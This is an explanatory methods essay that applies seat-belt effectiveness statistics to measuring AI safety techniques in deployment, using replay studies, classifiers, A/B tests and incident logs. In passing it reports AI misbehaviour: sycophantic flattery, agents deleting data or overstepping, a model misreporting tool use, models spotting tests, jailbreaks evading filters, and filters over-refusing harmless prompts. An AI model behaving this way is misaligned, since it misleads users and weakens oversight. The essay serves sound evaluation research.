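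Several studies that Cohen and Einav reviewed had found more deaths among people outside cars where belt use was higher. Cohen and Einav got the same result when they compared states and years. But this comparison also suggested that belts increased deaths among people inside cars, which is hardly believable. More likely, people buckle up more where driving is dangerous. When Cohen and Einav compared each state only with itself over time, higher belt use went with fewer deaths both inside and outside cars.

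Danger can also change within a state, so Cohen and Einav then used only the changes in belt use that the laws had caused. This works if the laws affected deaths only through belt use and if states didn't pass them in response to rising deaths. They argue that the timing of the laws depended mostly on crowded legislative agendas, and they found no sign that trends in deaths predicted it. With this method, they found that belt use clearly reduced deaths inside cars and had no significant effect on deaths outside them.

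This is evidence against a large Peltzman effect, but the test isn't precise enough to rule out a 6 percent effect. Their estimate and its standard error imply that a primary law that raised belt use from 31 to 53 percent could have changed deaths outside cars by anywhere from a 14 percent fall to an 11 percent rise.

In one version of their analysis, Cohen and Einav found that primary laws were associated with about 9 percent more deaths among people outside cars, which they couldn't explain. The increase was no longer significant when Anderson and colleagues added data up to 2019, and most of their other estimates for people outside cars were close to zero. But when they gave more weight to populous states, switching from secondary to primary enforcement was associated with more of these deaths in three of four analyses. Drivers may compensate a little, but the evidence is weak and depends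 on the choice of model.

### Whether the effectiveness figure is too high

The gap would also disappear if belts were less effective than NHTSA estimates. With use rising from 16 to 45 percent and no selective recruitment, an E of 29 percent would give the observed fall of 8.7 percent. That effectiveness is well below the direct estimates for front seats, and even below the 33 to 49 percent range from Evans's first study.

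It is tempting to use the law studies to choose between 45 and 60 percent. An E of 60 percent predicts a fall of 19 percent in the first eight states, which is even further from the observed figure. But that prediction again assumes that the people who ignored the laws were no more likely to crash than the rest. Three combinations fit the 8.7 percent about equally well:

| Effectiveness (E) | How likely those who ignored the law were to have a potentially fatal crash, relative to other drivers |
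|---|---|
| 29% | equally likely |
| 45% | twice as likely |
| 60% | three times as likely |

The rough figures for 2023 suggest that a ratio of two or three is plausible, so we can't determine which value of E is right just by studying deaths before and after a law. We would also need to measure how much more dangerously the remaining unbelted people drive. But these studies directly show what a law achieved, whatever the value of E, and that may be all a government needs to decide whether to pass one.

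### The people who still ride unbelted

The formula overestimates how much the first belt laws reduced deaths, but it underestimates how much deaths would fall if the last unbelted people buckled up. In 2024, 91.2 percent of adults in front seats wore belts. With an E of 45 percent, the formula predicts that deaths would have been 6.7 percent lower if everyone had worn one, or about 1,500 fewer than the 22,713 car and LTV occupant deaths that year.

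We can avoid the assumption about who crashes by starting from the unbelted people who died. NHTSA counted 9,758 of them in 2024. Belts with 45 percent effectiveness would have saved about 4,400 of them, which is 19 percent of all occupant deaths and almost three times the first estimate. Even at Partyka's 38 percent, belts would have saved about 3,700.

NHTSA's own, lower estimate for 2017 was that universal belt use would have saved another 2,549 people, about a quarter of the 10,116 who died unrestrained that year. Multiplying those deaths by 45 or 60 percent gives about 4,600 or 6,100, so the agency must have used a different calculation.

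## What has been estimated about AI safety techniques from systems in use

Suppose a company that runs an AI chatbot adopts a safety technique (a training method, filter, monitor or other measure meant to prevent harmful behaviour) and then reports fewer harmful responses. Much as with seat belts, the question is whether the technique caused the drop or whether the drop would have happened anyway.

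We can define effectiveness much as before, as the percentage of harmful responses that the technique would have prevented in the same conversations. Conversations differ in how easily they lead a model to do harm, as crashes differ in severity, so a lower rate of harmful responses may only mean that the conversations were milder. We are interested in production traffic, the real requests and tasks that a released system handles, rather than test prompts.

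Developers have an advantage over road safety researchers because they can give the same conversation to two models, while researchers can't repeat a real crash. But deciding whether a chatbot's response was harmful takes judgement, which makes harmful responses harder to count than deaths. Because there are so many conversations to judge, developers often leave this to another AI model, called a grader. Most of the estimates below come from the company that makes the product.

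### Production traffic before and after a change

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports on an update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, that was meant to improve its responses to people in distress. It estimates that the updated model fell short of the company's guidelines 65 percent less often than the 15 August version in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems. The reduction was also 65 percent for self-harm and suicide, and about 80 percent for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

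At the same time, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and began sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It says the 65 percent fall for self-harm followed "additional safeguards and the improved model", so that figure can't be credited to the retraining alone.

The rerouting could also have changed the rate by changing which conversations GPT-5 handled. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a post that the blogger Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September that OpenAI had started testing a system that could switch individual messages in sensitive chats to GPT-5 or a reasoning model. Suppose GPT-5 responds badly in 10 percent of its own users' sensitive conversations and in 4 percent of those rerouted to it, which are milder. If the two groups are equally large, its overall rate falls from 10 to 7 percent, a 30 percent reduction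 with no change in the model. If the rerouted conversations are harder, the rate rises instead, and selective recruitment under belt laws creates a similar problem.

Measurement errors matter greatly because conversations like these are so rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05 percent show signs of suicidal thinking and 0.03 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment. It warns that small differences in how it measures such events can change the numbers significantly, and that it must accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

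Suppose the old model gives 30 bad responses per million messages and the new one gives 10, a fall of 67 percent. If the grader also wrongly flags 20 good responses per million in both periods, the counts are 50 and 30, and the fall looks like 40 percent. If someone corrects this error between the two periods, the counts are 50 and 10, and the fall looks like 80 percent. A before-and-after figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the same grader, with the same instructions, judged both periods.

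Misbehaviour rates can also change while the model stays the same. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, measured this using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For many kinds of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed when the next model replaced it. Some of this weekly variation may come from OpenAI's edits to the model's standing instructions, whose effect the researchers couldn't separate from the effect of changes in what users asked.

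However, the October falls are probably too large to be ordinary drift. A fall of 65 percent means the old rate was nearly three times the new one. Williams and colleagues list 27 changes in the rate of prohibited content from one GPT-5 model to the next, and only four are that large, all of them increases. The comparison is rough because their categories differ from those in the October announcement, but it suggests that something OpenAI did had an effect. We can't tell from this which of OpenAI's changes was responsible.

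### Three measurements of the same update

OpenAI measured the update in two other ways. Automated graders scored the old and new versions of GPT-5 on sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations. For mental health, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27 to 92 percent, an 89 percent reduction in failures. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared the new model's responses with those of GPT-4o, an older model.

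| Area | Fall in production traffic | Fall in failures on difficult tests | Fall in clinicians' ratings, relative to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

We should expect some disagreement, since a technique, like a belt, can be more effective in some mixes of cases than in others. But OpenAI's choice of test conversations also favours the new model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled poorly. Because of this sample selection, a new model that failed just as often overall, but on different cases, would score better on these tests. The addendum says that the error rates don't represent average production traffic.

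The clinicians' figures use a different baseline, so they can't be used to tell which of the other two columns is right. The clinicians agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time, about what we would expect if each independently misjudged 15 percent of responses. With errors that common, a true fall in bad responses from 40 to 10 percent would be measured as a fall from 43 to 22 percent, which is a 49 percent reduction instead of 75 percent. Random errors make a technique look less effective than it is, as they do for seat belts.

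### Trials with users

An A/B test gives some users one version of a product and the rest another. If the developer assigns users at random, the two groups should bring similar conversations, which removes the main weakness of a before-and-after comparison. But the result still depends on which outcome the developer measures.

OpenAI ran such a test before it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The update turned out to make the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The A/B test had measured a small number of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and how much they used the product. On these measures, users seemed to like the new version.

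Nobody measured sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. People tend to like a chatbot that agrees with them, so a rise in sycophancy could even have improved the results. A randomised trial of seat belts would have a similar flaw if it recorded only how comfortable people found them.

The training made this worse because the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI was therefore partly testing the model on the same signal used to train it, so good ratings in the trial were weak evidence that anything else had gone well.

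OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, decided by 27 April that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and began restoring the old version the next day. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive test results. OpenAI's account does not include the rate of sycophantic responses for either version, so we know the update made the model more sycophantic but not by how much.

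The update also combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. A developer who tests techniques one at a time can therefore judge each one correctly and still be wrong about their combined effect.

Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on a user's computer and can ask the user to approve its actions. In auto mode, a classifier (a model trained to sort cases into categories) decides instead, and is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a controlled study of this safeguard with 1,053 paid testers, an analysis of real sessions and several rounds of adversarial testing.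 The company says auto mode matched or beat manual approval on every measure.

Manual approval may be a weak baseline. Anthropic found that users accept 93 percent of approval prompts. If they approved harmful actions as readily as all others, they would stop only 7 percent of them, and a classifier that stopped 20 percent would stop nearly three times as many. Users probably look harder at actions that seem dangerous, so the 7 percent figure is likely too low. Even so, comparing auto mode with manual approval doesn't show how many harmful actions auto mode prevents relative to having no check.

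The real sessions are harder to interpret than the controlled study. Before auto mode became the default, the people who used it had presumably chosen it, and their work or attitudes to risk may have differed from those of other users. Auto mode also hands control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. Analysts have to count those sessions as auto mode sessions, because counting them as manual would move many of the riskiest sessions into the comparison group and make auto mode look safer than it is.

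### Replaying real conversations through two models

Williams and colleagues come closest to the idea behind double pair comparison. They take a real ChatGPT conversation, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have a new model write the next response. A grader then checks the response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools or helping with violence. Doing the same with the old model gives misbehaviour rates for both models on the same kind of conversations, so a difference between the rates can't come from one model having had easier users. They used the method to forecast how GPT-5-series models would behave after release, then checked the forecasts against production traffic.

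Models can also recognise conventional tests, a problem that replay mostly avoids. When the researchers showed GPT-5.2 transcripts and asked whether each was a test or real use, it classified at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, conventional tests will make it look safer than it is in use.

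The table compares rates from replay with rates in production when GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2. Rates are per 100,000 responses. Each ratio is the new model's rate divided by the old model's, like the relative risk R for belts.

| Misbehaviour | Replay, old to new | Ratio | Production, old to new | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 26.2 to 15.9 | 0.61 | 24.9 to 15.9 | 0.64 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 19.7 to 12.0 | 0.61 | 13.2 to 11.4 | 0.86 |
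| Self-harm | 6.2 to 5.5 | 0.89 | 5.0 to 3.7 | 0.74 |
| Harassment | 37.6 to 36.5 | 0.97 | 56.0 to 63.4 | 1.13 |
| Sexual content | 100.3 to 92.1 | 0.92 | 88.7 to 110.2 | 1.24 |
| Hate | 14.3 to 25.1 | 1.76 | 17.8 to 39.0 | 2.19 |

In both comparisons, the new model gave a little under 40 percent fewer harmful responses involving violent wrongdoing. For harassment and sexual content, replay predicted a small fall in harmful responses, but production showed a rise. The same graders scored both sets of conversations, so agreement between the comparisons doesn't show that the graders were right. Estimates of belt effectiveness that all rely on police records have the same weakness.

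Across three model releases, replay correctly predicted the direction of 20 of 27 changes in the rates of prohibited content. OpenAI's usual test, built from real prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted 16 correctly. For the 13 changes in which the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted 12 correctly and the usual test 7, but nobody knows in advance which changes will be that large.

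Replay did worse against an even simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but it was not better on average (p = 0.66). It did better in the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the simple forecast in 8 of them.

Some forecasts were far off. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. For emotional reliance, the forecast was 10.6 and the real rate was 32.1, up from 12.6 under GPT-5.2. OpenAI said it had cut this kind of behaviour by about 80 percent in October 2025. The increase shows that a low rate under one model may not carry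 over to the next, but it doesn't prove that the October improvement was lost, because the two measurements may not be comparable.

To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's production conversations through the same model. Any gap between the replay and production then had to come mostly from the replay itself, for example because web searches returned different results. These gaps accounted for most of the largest errors. Without them, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This check is useful because it measures the method's error when the true difference is zero.

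Even a perfect replay would cover only the new model's next response. The user was reacting to the old model's earlier replies, so harm that builds up over weeks with a new model might not appear. That could be one reason for the miss on emotional reliance, although the researchers saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns. They also left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data.

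The researchers registered a first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, then revised them after the release but before they looked at the outcomes. After looking, they corrected two errors in the baselines, and both corrections made their own method look worse. They say the method's advantage over OpenAI's usual test (p = 0.047 after the corrections) should no longer count as a confirmed prediction.

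Replay is harder when the AI system is an agent that edits files and runs commands, because what it does next depends on what those commands return. It would also be unsafe to let an untested model run commands on live systems. Williams and colleagues instead had another model invent plausible results, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model was shown a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, so it would be wrong 50 percent of the time if it couldn't tell them apart. It was wrong 11.6 percent of the time at first, and 49.5 percent after the simulator got access to the original session, the code and records of earlier commands.

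People outside the company can use a weaker version of the method with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64 percent of the time. An outside researcher could therefore check a developer's claim of a large improvement, but probably not a claim of a 20 percent improvement.

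All of these comparisons are between whole models. GPT-5.4 differs from GPT-5.2 in many ways, so a ratio of 0.61 for violent wrongdoing measures the combined effect of everything OpenAI changed. Estimating the effect of one safety technique would require two versions of a model that differ only in that technique.

### What a filter blocks and what it misses

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters that monitor conversations with Claude and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the company's tests of the first version, the share of successful jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) fell from 86 percent without the filter to 4.4 percent with it, an effectiveness of 95 percent against the attacks in the test. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the filter also required 23.7 percent more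 computing and refused an additional 0.38 percent of harmless queries.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from live use for the next version of the filter. The filter ran on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a filter scores conversations without acting on them. A first stage that needs little computation passed about 5.5 percent of the traffic to a stronger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent of queries. Anthropic puts the additional computation at about 1 percent.

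The company describes this as an 87 percent drop in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. But Cunningham and colleagues also report a production refusal rate of 0.073 percent for their own implementation of the older design, which would make the drop only about 32 percent. Two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one, at 0.038 and 0.036 percent. We would use the 0.38 percent figure to judge how much the product improved, and the 0.073 percent figure to judge how much the new design contributed.

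In Anthropic's summary, 0.05 percent is the refusal rate on harmless queries, but in the paper it is the proportion of all queries refused. If some of the refused queries were attempts to get help with weapons, then harmless refusals made up less than 0.05 percent of all queries. This makes little difference to estimates of how much the filter inconveniences users, but it matters a great deal for estimating how many attacks it caught.

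A flag rate can't show how well a filter works. Suppose that 20 of every million queries are real attempts to get help with weapons and the filter flags 500. It might catch 19 of the 20 attempts (95 percent) along with 481 harmless queries, or 5 of the 20 (25 percent) along with 495 harmless ones. The flag rate is 0.05 percent in both cases. Someone could read all 500 flagged queries and count the real attempts, but the attempts that the filter missed would be among the other 999,500.

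The evidence that the filter stops attacks therefore comes from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to break a system. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the new system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. The rate per attempt is about 73 percent lower, but a single discovery is little evidence for that figure. If the two systems were equally hard to break and attempts were independent, a result at least this favourable to the new one would happen about 15 percent of the time. The two filters also protected different Claude models.

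Red-teaming, like a laboratory crash test, uses harsh, controlled conditions, but its mix of attacks differs from the mix in real use. The paper's main findings come from participants in Anthropic's bounty programme, which set their targets and paid for results. Cunningham and colleagues also thank the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and the non-profit FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system. This provided some outside scrutiny, but the figures above are Anthropic's own.

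A before-and-after comparison of real misuse would be difficult even with perfect records. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the release of Claude Opus 4 as the first deployment under the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, so the model and its safeguards were released together. Anthropic also introduced a bounty programme for finding jailbreaks, further classifiers that check conversations afterwards, and partnerships to share threat intelligence. If misuse had then fallen or stayed at zero, any of these changes could have been the reason.

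### Incident reports

Some of the most detailed information about AI systems in use comes from cases that went wrong. Anthropic keeps an internal log of misbehaviour by its agents. Its examples include an agent that deleted parts of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that tried to change a live database. The company says the models were overeager and took initiative the user hadn't intended.

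Like FARS, an incident log records failures but not the occasions when a safeguard prevented one. It also omits the total number of uses. If a company records ten incidents in each of two years, and use of its product triples from the first year to the second, the rate of incidents per use has fallen by two thirds, but the log shows ten incidents both years.

FARS is better than an incident log in two ways. It has a fixed rule for which crashes to include, whereas a company usually decides which incidents to log and publish. Many of the cars in FARS also carried a second occupant who can serve as a control for the severity of the crash. Incident logs rarely include a comparable control, so we usually can't tell whether a year with fewer incidents had better safeguards or just easier tasks.

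A new safeguard can also change what share of incidents the company notices. OpenAI paused internal use of a model that works on long tasks after incidents with it, then rebuilt the safeguards, adding monitoring that covers a whole sequence of actions instead of one action at a time. Suppose there were 40 incidents in the year before a change like this, and staff noticed a quarter of them and logged 10. If the new safeguards cut incidents to 20 the next year but better monitoring catches three quarters of them, the number logged rises to 15 even though actual incidents fell by half.

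OpenAI also turned the failures it had observed into tests, and reports that improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. This is a sensible use of incident records, since a single case is enough to show that a failure can happen and is worth testing for. The claim about production is harder to assess, because OpenAI changed the model's training and its monitoring in the same period, and because tests built from past failures are most informative about failures the company already knows about.

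Very rare failures may not appear in any of these records. Williams and colleagues point out that a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably be absent from a replay of 1 million. It would probably also be absent from a trial with few users or a month of filtered traffic. If a technique is meant to prevent something that rare, we would expect a record with no incidents whether or not the technique works.

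## How to set up a paired comparison for an AI safety technique

Incident logs for AI systems rarely include anything like the second person in the car, but a second kind of incident can sometimes serve as the control. Suppose a safety technique prevents one kind of harm and has no effect on another, and both become more common as tasks get riskier. The number of incidents of the second kind then indicates how risky the tasks were.

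To evaluate devices that prevent crashes altogether, road safety researchers compare the crashes a device should prevent with other crashes of the same vehicles, a method called induced exposure. *Effectiveness of low speed autonomous emergency braking in real-world rear-end crashes* (2015) used this method on data pooled from several countries and found 38 percent fewer rear-end crashes among cars that brake automatically at low speeds.

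### The procedure

1. Name the harm that the technique should prevent. This is the target incident, and its definition should be narrow enough that two people reading the same record would agree on whether it happened.
2. Choose a control incident, which the same risky tasks make more likely but which the technique doesn't affect.
3. Make the system log, for every task, whether the technique was running.
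4. Count target and control incidents with and without the technique, using the same rules for both groups.
5. In each group, divide target incidents by control incidents. Then divide the ratio with the technique by the ratio without it. The result is R, and E = 100 × (1 − R).

An analyst should write down the definitions before looking at any counts. Otherwise it is easy to try several control incidents and keep the one that gives the answer the analyst likes best.

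### A hypothetical example

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that writes and runs software. The company offers a filter that blocks any command that would delete data outside the customer's project. Customers choose whether to turn the filter on, and 10,000 of the 20,000 accounts do.

In a target incident, the agent deletes data that nobody asked it to touch. In a control incident, the agent breaks the customer's program with a bad edit, which the filter doesn't check. Long tasks, vague instructions and tangled code make both more likely. All the numbers are invented.

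| Accounts | Target incidents | Control incidents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 240 | 200 | 1.2 |
| With the filter | 90 | 150 | 0.6 |

Control incidents were 25 percent lower in the accounts with the filter, although the filter does nothing about bad edits, so those customers seem to have had safer tasks. Without the filter, we would expect them to have had 25 percent fewer target incidents than the other group, which is 180 instead of 240. They had 90, so the filter prevented half. The ratio of ratios gives the same answer, since R is 0.6/1.2, or 0.5, and E is 50 percent. The naive comparison divides 90 by 240 and gives a reduction of 62.5 percent because it does not adjust for the difference in control incidents.

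If the four counts are independent, the 95 percent interval for E is about 31 to 64 percent. They may not be independent, because one badly configured account could produce a dozen incidents. Resampling whole accounts and repeating the calculation gives a more reliable interval.

### Adopting a technique and running it

Now suppose the logs show that some of the "protected" accounts had switched the filter off. These accounts had 30 target incidents and 25 control incidents. Moving them to the other group gives:

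| Filter | Target incidents | Control incidents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not running | 270 | 225 | 1.2 |
| Running | 60 | 125 | 0.48 |

R is now 0.48/1.2, or 0.4, so the filter is 60 percent effective when it runs. The earlier 50 percent is also correct, but it measures the effect of adopting the filter, including periods when customers had turned it off. A sixth of the adopters' control incidents (25 of 150) happened in accounts with the filter off, so the effect of adopting it is five sixths of 60 percent, or 50 percent.

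A company needs the 50 percent figure to know what it gained by offering the filter, while an engineer needs the 60 percent figure to judge the filter's design. Reporting 60 percent as the company's gain would be like reporting the effectiveness of a seat belt as the effect of a seat belt law.

Moving the accounts that switched the filter off is safe only if their tasks were similar to those of the other accounts. Here, they had 30 target incidents and 25 control incidents, a ratio of 1.2, which is the same as for accounts that never had the filter. If their ratio had been 2, they might have switched the filter off because their work involved deleting a lot of data, and the two groups would no longer be comparable.

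This comparison requires automatic logs of whether the filter was running, much as an event data recorder logs whether a seat belt was buckled. It's best to log this separately for each task, because a filter that is on in the account settings can still time out, or a user can override it for a single command.

### Finding a control incident

Epidemiologists call the control incident a negative control outcome. According to Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, the treatment must not cause or prevent this outcome, and the negative control must share the sources of bias that affect the main outcome. They suggest listing the causes of the main outcome, collecting candidate outcomes that the treatment can't affect, and checking which of those share the important causes.

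An event that meets one condition tends to fail the other. In our example, slow responses from the agent would meet the first condition, but they depend mostly on how busy the servers are and little on the task. Unwanted deletions inside the project have nearly the same causes as the target incident, but the filter could easily affect them, because an agent blocked by the filter may delete something else instead.

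Researchers mostly use negative controls to detect bias. If the filter seems to prevent bad edits, which it can't affect, something else must differ between the groups. Dividing by the control count also corrects for the bias, but only if the difference in tasks changes both kinds of incident by the same proportion. Subtracting the control's bias instead requires a similar assumption, and Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) warn in *Negative controls* that we can't generally assume the bias is the same size, or even in the same direction, for both outcomes.

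When the assumption fails, the correction can make the estimate worse. Suppose customers with the filter face the same risk of deletions as everyone else but employ better programmers, who catch bad edits early. The filter halves target incidents from 240 to 120, and the better programmers reduce control incidents from 200 to 150. Comparing target incidents alone gives the correct reduction of 50 percent, but the paired comparison gives (120/150)/(240/200), or 0.67, a reduction of only 33 percent. In simulations by Penning de Vries and Groenwold, a more elaborate correction with two negative controls sometimes gave considerably more bias than no correction.

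A second control incident helps catch this. Suppose the agent also sometimes installs the wrong version of a software package, which happened 150 times without the filter and 75 times with it. With this as the control, R is (90/75)/(240/150), or 0.75, and the filter appears to be 25 percent effective instead of 50. The two controls can't both be valid, and we don't know which one is wrong, so we shouldn't trust the 50 percent estimate.

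With many negative controls, an analyst can estimate how large such errors usually are and widen the interval around the main result accordingly. Bots and colleagues describe a version of this method whose inventors used 37 controls in one study and 67 in another. Few AI products have that many kinds of incident, but three or four controls seem realistic and would at least show whether the estimate depends heavily on which control is used.

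Another check is to look at the period before anyone had the technique. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* gives an example from a study of flu vaccination among older people. Vaccinated people were hospitalised less often during the flu season, but the association was virtually the same before the season began, when the vaccine had no flu to prevent. This suggests that healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated.

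For the filter, we would calculate the ratio of target to control incidents in the months before it was available. If that ratio was already 1.0 for future adopters and 1.2 for everyone else, the filter lowered the adopters' ratio from 1.0 to 0.6, and E is 40 percent instead of 50 percent. This assumes that the difference between the groups would have stayed the same without the filter.

### What goes wrong, and in which direction

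The next table shows how several problems would change the estimate if the filter truly prevented half of the target incidents. The sizes of the errors are invented, but their directions should hold more generally.

| Problem | Assumed size | Estimated E (true value 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| The technique includes a monitor that notices more incidents | Without it, a third of target incidents go unnoticed | 25% |
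| The technique also prevents control incidents | It prevents a fifth of them | 38% |
| The technique causes control incidents | It raises them by a fifth | 58% |
| Careful developers adopt first | Without the technique, they would have 1.0 target incidents per control incident, and others 1.2 | 58% |
| A new model arrives together with the technique | The model alone cuts target incidents by a fifth | 60% |
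| Customers misreport whether they used the technique, regardless of what happened | A tenth of those without it claim to have had it | 44% |
| Only customers without a target incident make false claims | A tenth of the control incidents move to the protected group, and no target incidents do | 60% |

A company could keep a monitor from distorting the counts by taking them from a separate source, such as requests to restore deleted files. It could also run the monitor silently on unprotected accounts, so that incidents in both groups are equally likely to be detected.

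A filter can affect more of the traffic than its designers intended. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested one that screens prompts before they reach a language model. The share of harmful prompts that got an answer fell from 73.2 to 2.4 percent, but refusals of safe prompts rose from 3 to 27 out of 250. If some of the refused safe prompts would have led to control incidents, blocking them would also remove those incidents and make the filter look less effective than it is. The safe prompts in this test were written to sound dangerous, so the effect on everyday requests is probably smaller.

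If careful developers' habits make deletions and bad edits rarer by the same proportion, the effect of those habits cancels out of the paired estimate. Their care biases the estimate only if they are especially careful about deletions, which is plausible, since worrying about deletions is a good reason to turn on the filter.

If a technique and a new model are released on the same day, and the model affects one kind of incident more than the other, the control incident can't be used to separate their effects. A new model that deletes less makes the filter look better than it is, and one that takes more initiative could make it look worse. A company can avoid the problem by releasing the filter a few weeks before or after the model, or by running the new model without the filter in some accounts.

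A company can easily replace self-reported use with its own logs. A regulator surveying many companies would find it harder to avoid relying on each company's word about whether a safeguard was in place. A company that has just had an incident might exaggerate its safeguards to avoid blame, which would make them look less effective than they are. Investigators might instead assume that a safeguard was off because the harm occurred, which would make it look too effective.

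### How many incidents it takes

With n incidents in each cell, the sum-of-reciprocals formula used earlier for belts gives a standard error of √(4/n) for log R. A halving changes log R by 0.693. To just reach significance at the usual 5 percent level, the change has to be 1.96 standard errors, so

n = 4 × (1.96/0.693)² = 32.

We therefore need about 32 incidents in each of the four cells. This is approximate because the counts can't all be equal if one ratio is half the other. For example, 40 control incidents in each group, 40 target incidents without the technique and 20 with it would also just reach significance.

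If a study is just large enough for an observed halving of harm to be statistically significant, it has only about a 50 percent chance of a significant result when the technique truly halves the harm, because the observed reduction will be smaller than the true one about half the time. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes about 65 incidents per cell. For a technique that prevents a fifth of the harm, even a 50 percent chance takes about 310 incidents per cell.

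Choosing a type of control incident that occurs often makes the estimate of R more precise. If there are enough control incidents to make their contribution to the error negligible, 24 target incidents without the technique and 12 with it are enough to detect a halving of risk. Tasks without incidents don't improve the precision of R, however many there are.

A large ratio between small counts can be weak evidence of a real difference. *PresenceBench* (2026), an evaluation of how language models adapt to a user's state, recorded 6 safety failures in 72 cases when the model followed a policy for adapting, and 1 in 72 when it didn't. Although the first count is six times the second, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 12 percent of the time (p = 0.116). The paper treats the increase as a hypothesis for later work.

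If there are no target incidents, the ratio of ratios is useless, but we can still put an upper limit on the risk. If each use has a probability p of causing harm, the probability that n independent uses cause no harm is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule, for samples of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

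So a million uses without harm are compatible with a risk of up to 3 in a million. For a product that handles 100 million tasks a year, that would mean up to 300 harms a year.

The real limit is usually higher than 3/n. A customer who runs the same task every night for a year adds closer to one independent use than to 365. If people notice only half of the incidents, the limit doubles to 6/n. An audit may also need several examples to detect a new kind of failure. Williams and colleagues assumed their audit would need ten examples, and allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour. With about 700,000 sampled responses, they could rule out only new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000, whereas the 3/n rule would give 1 in 233,000.

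### When to randomise or replay instead

Unlike belt researchers, developers can often run a randomised trial or replay the same case, and should then prefer that to the paired comparison.

Randomising is easiest while a company is still introducing a technique. If the company can't apply a filter to every account at once, it can choose the first accounts by lottery. A trial is also reasonable when nobody knows whether the filter prevents enough harm to justify the legitimate work it blocks. Once there is good evidence that a technique prevents serious harm, withholding it for a trial raises the same objection as assigning people to ride without seat belts.

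In a randomised trial with equal groups, we can compare target incidents directly, so a halving just reaches significance with 24 incidents without the technique and 12 with it. Control incidents are still worth counting because they should be about equal in the two groups. If they aren't, the lottery or the logging has failed, or the technique has a side effect. Customers may also switch the filter off, as in the example. Comparing the groups as the lottery assigned them stays fair whatever customers do afterwards, and it measures the effect of offering the filter.

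The company also has to decide what to randomise. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) randomised individual steps within a task. In one test, an AI agent handled orders for simulated customers. Each time it proposed a tool action, such as cancelling an order, a coin toss determined whether the action went to review or straight through. Each run contains many coin tosses, so fairly few runs can show which actions are worth reviewing. Review improved the agent's success rate for several kinds of order handling. In a second test environment, the effect of review varied with the agent and the capability involved.

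Adding up the effects of single reviews can give the wrong estimate for a rule to review everything, because an early review may lead the agent to drop a plan, so the later steps never happen. The coin tosses also produce few runs that follow any one rule throughout. With ten decisions in a task, only 1 run in 1,024 would have no reviews. Sawarni and colleagues can still estimate the effect of a rule, but only with extra modelling assumptions. If the only question is whether to run a filter all the time, randomising whole tasks or accounts is more direct.

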